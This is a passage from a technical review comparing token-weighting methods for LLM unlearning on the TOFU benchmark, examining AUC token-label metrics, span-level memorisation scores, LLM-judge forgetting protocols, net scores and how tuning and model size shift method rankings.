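The usual score for this is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each point on the curve comes from a hard mask that selects every token whose weight is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold adds target tokens to the mask, but also ordinary ones. The curve plots the share of target tokens that the mask selects against the share of ordinary tokens it selects, for every threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a random target token has a higher weight than a random ordinary token, so random weights score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1.

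Suppose a method gives six tokens of the Montenegro answer these weights:

| | "Opt" | "respectable" | "Wait" | "worked" | "ometrist" | "her" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If "Opt", "Wait" and "ometrist" are the targets, there are nine pairs of a target and an ordinary token. The target has the higher weight in six of them, so the AUC is 0.67. If the labels cover only the first token of each profession, "ometrist" becomes ordinary, and the same weights give an AUC of 0.88.

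Two groups have measured AUC on TOFU's 10% split, using different labels. Koh and colleagues used the hand labels of Yang and colleagues, then repeated the test with short phrases extracted by a model. Yüce and colleagues used the GPT labels of Zhou and colleagues.

| Token weight | Hand labels | Extracted phrases | GPT labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (ETW) | at least 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.67–0.68 |
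| Importance, $1-p$ | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Noun mask | – | 0.62 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Saturation, $p^\beta$ | chance or below | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| SEUL's probability mask, Selective Unlearning | – | – | 0.54–0.63 |
| ATWU's learned weights | – | – | 0.75 |

With the hand labels, entropy beat every other method by at least 0.06. With the GPT labels, it did no better than importance or a list of nouns, and ATWU was clearly ahead of all three. With the extracted phrases, Koh and colleagues still call ETW the best, but the noun mask selected 58% of the target tokens and 34% of the ordinary ones, which gives an AUC of 0.62, higher than ETW's 0.58.

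The low scores for saturation add no information, because saturation ranks the tokens in exactly the opposite order from importance. The two AUCs must therefore add up to 1, as 0.46 and 0.54 do.

Differences in labels could easily explain why the two groups disagree about entropy. When Koh and colleagues changed only the labels, the AUC fell by 0.12 for importance and by at least 0.14 for entropy. Each drop is larger than either entropy's lead in one study or ATWU's lead in the other. But importance scored almost the same with hand labels as with GPT labels, so changing labels doesn't affect every method equally.

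The groups also combined the answers differently, which may matter. Yüce and colleagues ranked the tokens within each answer and averaged the results. Koh and colleagues drew one curve for the whole split, which apparently also compares tokens from different answers. If the model has memorised an answer perfectly, $1-p$ is tiny for every token in it, including the targets, so those targets rank below ordinary words from other answers when the tokens are ranked together. ETW avoids this problem by rescaling its weights to average 1 in each answer, which could have given it an advantage in Koh and colleagues' test.

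The choice of test answers probably doesn't explain ATWU's lead. Its AUC varied by about 0.09 from answer to answer, so the average over 400 answers should be accurate to within about 0.01. But the comparison is slightly uneven because ATWU trains its scorer on this forget set, while the entropy and noun methods need no training.

AUC also doesn't show how much of the forget loss falls on ordinary tokens, because it ignores how common the targets are. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* counts 25.5% of the answer tokens in TOFU's 1% split as targets, 27.5% in the 5% split and 28.2% in the 10% split. The noun mask in the earlier example caught 80% of the targets and 45% of the ordinary tokens. If 28% of all tokens are targets, 59% of the tokens in that mask are ordinary. Some forget answers contain no targets by this count. They have no AUC, so an average over answers leaves them out,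 even though any forget loss on them is misplaced.

### Did the model lose the information?

Wang, Zeng and colleagues, who proposed SEUL, adapted two existing memorisation scores so that they count only the marked spans. Sensitive memorization accuracy (S-MA) is the share of marked tokens that the model predicts correctly when it sees the original text before them. If $s$ is the set of marked tokens,

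$$\text{S-MA}(x)=\frac{\sum_{t}\mathbb{1}\{x_t\in s \text{ and } x_t \text{ is the model's top guess}\}}{\sum_t \mathbb{1}\{x_t\in s\}}$$

Suppose the marked tokens are "Wait", "er", "Opt" and "ometrist", and the unlearned model misses "Wait" and "Opt" but predicts the other two correctly. S-MA is then 50%, although the model can't name either profession without being given its first token. If the answer has 30 tokens and the model gets all the ordinary ones right, its accuracy over the whole answer is 93%, which hides most of the forgetting.

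Sensitive extraction likelihood (S-EL) instead lets the model write. The model continues the document from each possible starting point, and the score examines every run of $n$ tokens in its continuation that includes part of a marked span. The share of those runs that also occur in the rest of the original is the overlap, S-OVL. S-EL is the average overlap over all starting points:

$$\text{S-EL}_n(x)=\frac{1}{T-n}\sum_{t=1}^{T-n}\text{S-OVL}_n\big(\text{continuation of } x_{<t},\ x_{\ge t}\big)$$

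where $T$ is the length of the document. Take $n=2$ and two starting points. After "her father was an", the model writes "Optician". The pair "Opt", "ician" includes a marked token but isn't in the original, so the overlap is 0. After "her father was an Opt", the model writes "ometrist" and a full stop, which matches the original, so the overlap is 1. The average is 0.5. Wang, Zeng and colleagues use $n=10$. Their printed formula differs slightly from this description, because it checks only the marked part of each run against the original, and that part always matches.

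On all five models tested, SEUL led to a lower S-MA (accuracy on marked tokens) than gradient ascent on whole passages. This isn't always evidence of selective forgetting. On Llama-2-7B, S-MA was 12% after SEUL and 22% after gradient ascent, but SEUL had also lowered accuracy on all tokens much further, so the model had forgotten more of everything. GPT-Neo 125M provides better evidence, because SEUL left it with a lower S-MA (16% compared with 23%) and a slightly higher accuracy on all tokens (29.5% compared with 26.8%).

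Both scores depend on the original wording, so they can miss a fact that the model states in other words. Word overlap between whole answers is even less reliable. A common version, ROUGE-L, counts the words that two texts share in the same order. It gives a high score to "her father was a plumber", which repeats most of the original answer's words without revealing his profession, and a low score to "he tested people's eyesight for a living", which does reveal it.

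Cong and colleagues found this problem in real outputs. Their own method, D2F, removed 89% of the target knowledge, but the model's answers to forget questions still had an overlap of 0.52 with the originals. Selective Unlearning removed only 68% of the knowledge but reduced the overlap to 0.18, so it would appear to forget far more than D2F if judged by overlap.

### Asking in many ways and judging the answers

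Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, replaced word overlap with a language model as judge. The same paper introduced JensUn, which trains the model to answer forget questions with "No idea". Its test of forgetting has four steps:

1. Several language models write paraphrases of each forget question, 15 in one experiment and 9 in another.
2. The unlearned model answers every paraphrase. It then answers each one again after reading three random questions and answers from the retain set, which encourage it to reply instead of refusing.
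3. The judge sees the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decides whether the reply is correct.
4. A fact counts as forgotten only if every reply is wrong.

On 360 questions that people also judged, the language model's judgments closely matched theirs, while ROUGE-L scores matched them poorly. Testing many versions of each question, instead of asking it once, raised the measured knowledge by 31% for the original Llama-3.2-3B and by up to 43% for unlearned models.

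This protocol tests only what a user can obtain by asking. Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned unlearned models on other data and stored their weights at lower precision, since either change can bring back knowledge that unlearning only hid. JensUn did well in both tests. The comparison of token-weighting methods by Yüce and colleagues includes neither test, so it can't show which methods remove knowledge rather than just hide it.

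### The net score

Yüce and colleagues use this protocol with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge and combine the results into one number. Let $J_f$ be the share of forget questions for which at least one reply is correct, and $J_r$ the average share of correct replies to paraphrased retain questions. The share forgotten, $F$, and the share of retained knowledge lost, $R$, are

$$F=1-\frac{J_f}{J_f^{\mathrm{original}}}, \qquad R=1-\frac{J_r}{J_r^{\mathrm{original}}}$$

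and the net score is $F-R$. All three count as zero if they come out negative. ATWU reduced $J_f$ on Llama-3.2-1B from 93.1% to 14.5%, so $F$ is 84.4%. It reduced $J_r$ from 43.0% to 40.3%, so $R$ is 6.3% and the net score is 78.1.

The paper calls $F$ "forget quality", but TOFU uses that name for a different score. TOFU's score measures closeness to a retrained model, while $F$ is highest when the model never answers correctly. A retrained model would sometimes guess correctly, and the judge would count those guesses as remaining knowledge. Yüce and colleagues do not report $F$ for a retrained model, so it is unclear at what value over-forgetting begins.

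The net score also uses the worst case for forgetting and an average for retention. It gives a percentage point of forgetting and a percentage point of retention the same weight, although the retain set is nine times as large as the forget set on the 10% split.

The judge's mistakes could distort the worst case, because a single wrongly accepted reply makes a fact count as remembered. People checked 440 judgements and found eight replies wrongly accepted and seven wrongly rejected. These mistakes don't seem to accumulate much across paraphrases, since the judge found remaining knowledge for only 4.8% of the forget questions after ATWU on the 8B model.

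### Eight token-weighting methods compared

The main comparison of token-weighting methods uses Llama-3.2-1B and TOFU's 10% split. The table adds gradient difference, a baseline that weights all tokens equally, which Yüce and colleagues list in an appendix, separately from the eight methods. The extraction gap is extraction strength on the retain set minus extraction strength on the forget set, so higher is better.

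| Method | Choice of tokens | Forget loss | Extraction gap | Forgotten | Retained knowledge lost | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | None | Gradient ascent | 0.550 | 37.8% | 13.0% | 24.8 |
| Selective Unlearning, neural | Two assistant models | Gradient ascent | 0.514 | 31.3% | 4.1% | 27.2 |
| UNDIAL, focused version | Nouns | Imitation of adjusted predictions | 0.712 | 40.9% | 5.6% | 35.4 |
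| SEUL | Low probability | Gradient ascent | 0.574 | 42.6% | 6.9% | 35.6 |
| ETW | Entropy | Gradient ascent | 0.572 | 48.7% | 9.3% | 39.4 |
| Selective Unlearning, n-gram | Two n-gram models | Gradient ascent | 0.559 | 55.4% | 15.8% | 39.7 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | Saturation only | Saturating | 0.696 | 50.0% | 8.5% | 41.5 |
| SatImp | Importance | Saturating | 0.704 | 64.7% | 4.1% | 60.7 |
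| ATWU | Learned weights | Saturating, weight also in the exponent | 0.717 | 84.4% | 6.3% | 78.1 |

The scores range from 27.2 to 78.1, but this range reflects differences in forget loss as well as in the choice of tokens. The four selective methods that use gradient ascent are the fairest to compare with the baseline, and they gained a modest 2 to 15 points over equal weights. All the methods with a saturating loss did better than these four.

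Even perfect token selection might not improve gradient ascent much further. With this loss, ETW scored 39.4, the n-gram version of Selective Unlearning scored 39.7, and the oracle labels scored 39.5, even though the oracle labels choose tokens much better than either method. The n-gram version forgot more than the oracle run (55% compared with 47%) but damaged twice as much retained knowledge (16% compared with 8%). A developer who cares most about retained knowledge would therefore prefer the oracle run, despite the nearly equal net scores.

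Some methods that don't choose tokens also did well. On the same model and split, NPO had a net score of 54.6, higher than six of the eight token-weighting methods. JensUn had a net score of 82.8, higher than ATWU, but it damaged the model's writing here too. The model's writing scored 23.5% on general instructions, where 50% means equal quality.

Tests of general ability hardly distinguish the eight methods. MMLU accuracy stayed between 44.8% and 45.5%, compared with 45.1% before unlearning. On general instructions, all eight scored at least 51.5%, and SEUL scored 59.5%. Unlearning probably didn't make SEUL's model a better writer. The published instruction scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a test with only 100 prompts, where chance could easily shift a result by five points. The methods differed in how much they damaged the model's knowledge of other invented authors,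 which MMLU doesn't cover.

### The ranking depends on the score

The noun mask nearly ties with ATWU on extraction gap (0.712 compared with 0.717), but its net score from the judge is less than half of ATWU's. JensUn has the best net score, but its extraction gap of 0.537 is among the worst.

Extraction strength requires an exact match through to the end of the answer, so one late change can hide remaining knowledge. A model that reproduces the whole Montenegro answer but ends it with an exclamation mark scores 0, even though its output includes both professions. Training against nouns can presumably have a similar effect by changing the wording enough to prevent recitation while the model still answers a rephrased question.

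TOFU's forget quality gives a third ranking. In Koh and colleagues' tests on the same model and split, ETW and NPO passed while SatImp failed. But SatImp is well ahead of ETW when scored by the judge, which doesn't penalise over-forgetting of the target.

### The effect of tuning

Yüce and colleagues tuned each method on the 1B model with 50 automated trials, starting from the settings its authors recommend. They selected the trial with the best extraction gap because judging one round of final models cost about $180. The final table therefore ranks methods by a judged score that they were not tuned for. A method whose extraction gap is a poor guide to its judged forgetting, such as the noun mask, might do better with different settings.

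The search sometimes chose values far from the published ones. It set ETW's temperature to 0.16, whereas Koh and colleagues used 1.5 for the same model and split. If both papers define temperature the same way, the lower value makes ETW almost a different method. In the earlier example, a temperature of 1.5 gave the memorised "Opt" slightly more weight than the verb "worked", but at 0.16 the verb gets virtually all the weight. This may help explain why ETW beat NPO in Koh and colleagues' tests but trailed it by 15 points here.

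The search also changed SatImp's importance factor to $(1-p)^{0.17}$, which is 0.46 at a probability of 0.99 and 0.89 at 0.5. This factor therefore gives a token with probability 0.5 only about twice the weight of a memorised one. SatImp's saturation exponent was 1.43, compared with 2.14 for weighted gradient ascent, and a lower exponent allows stronger suppression. Much of SatImp's 19-point lead over weighted gradient ascent may therefore come from the strength of its forget loss and not from its choice of tokens.

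Tuning can make a large difference to RMU, which selects no tokens. Wang, Zhou and colleagues had earlier found it worse on TOFU than several preference-based methods. When Yüce and colleagues also searched over the layer it disturbs and the strength of the disturbance, it came within six points of ATWU's net score on the 8B model. RMU was ahead on extraction gap, at 0.956 compared with 0.940. Singh and colleagues and Dorna and colleagues, who tuned the learning rate separately for each method, also found RMU competitive.

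Settings that work for one forget set can fail on another. Yüce and colleagues tuned on the 10% split and used the same settings for the smaller ones. On the 1B model, JensUn's net score fell from 82.8 on the 10% split to 2.7 on the 5% split, where it destroyed 97% of the retained knowledge. The reused settings may also have contributed to ATWU's weak results on the 1% split, along with its small number of scorer updates.

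### Small models, invented authors and home advantage

Model size can also reverse a ranking. On the 10% split, NPO beat SimNPO by 21 points on the 1B model and lost to it by 20 points on the 8B model. Yüce and colleagues tested only three of the eight token-weighting methods on the larger model: weighted gradient ascent, SatImp and ATWU. These kept the same order, but the test doesn't show whether entropy or noun selection would improve with size. The 8B model is also small compared with the models that companies offer to the public.

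Both studies of token selection and the comparison of eight methods use TOFU's fictional authors. A model may learn about a real person from thousands of documents in many styles, rather than from 20 similar answers as in TOFU, so it can retain a fact after unlearning one text. Weighted gradient ascent scored far below SatImp on TOFU but slightly above it on RWKU, which uses real people.

Researchers also usually test their own method against other people's, and theirs usually wins. ETW was the best token weight in the paper that introduced it but came fifth of eight in Yüce and colleagues' comparison. Selective Unlearning looked competitive with NPO in its original paper, but when Cong and colleagues tested it, it forgot 68% of the target knowledge and kept 60% of the knowledge it was meant to keep, compared with 85% and 70% for DPO. Researchers know their own method best and spend the most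 time on its settings, so it can win without any dishonesty.

ATWU and D2F each performed best in their own papers. Cong and colleagues included only one other token-selecting method, Selective Unlearning, in their main comparison. D2F's 89% forgetting and ATWU's 95% on the 8B model were measured with different models, questions and judges, so they don't show which method forgets more.
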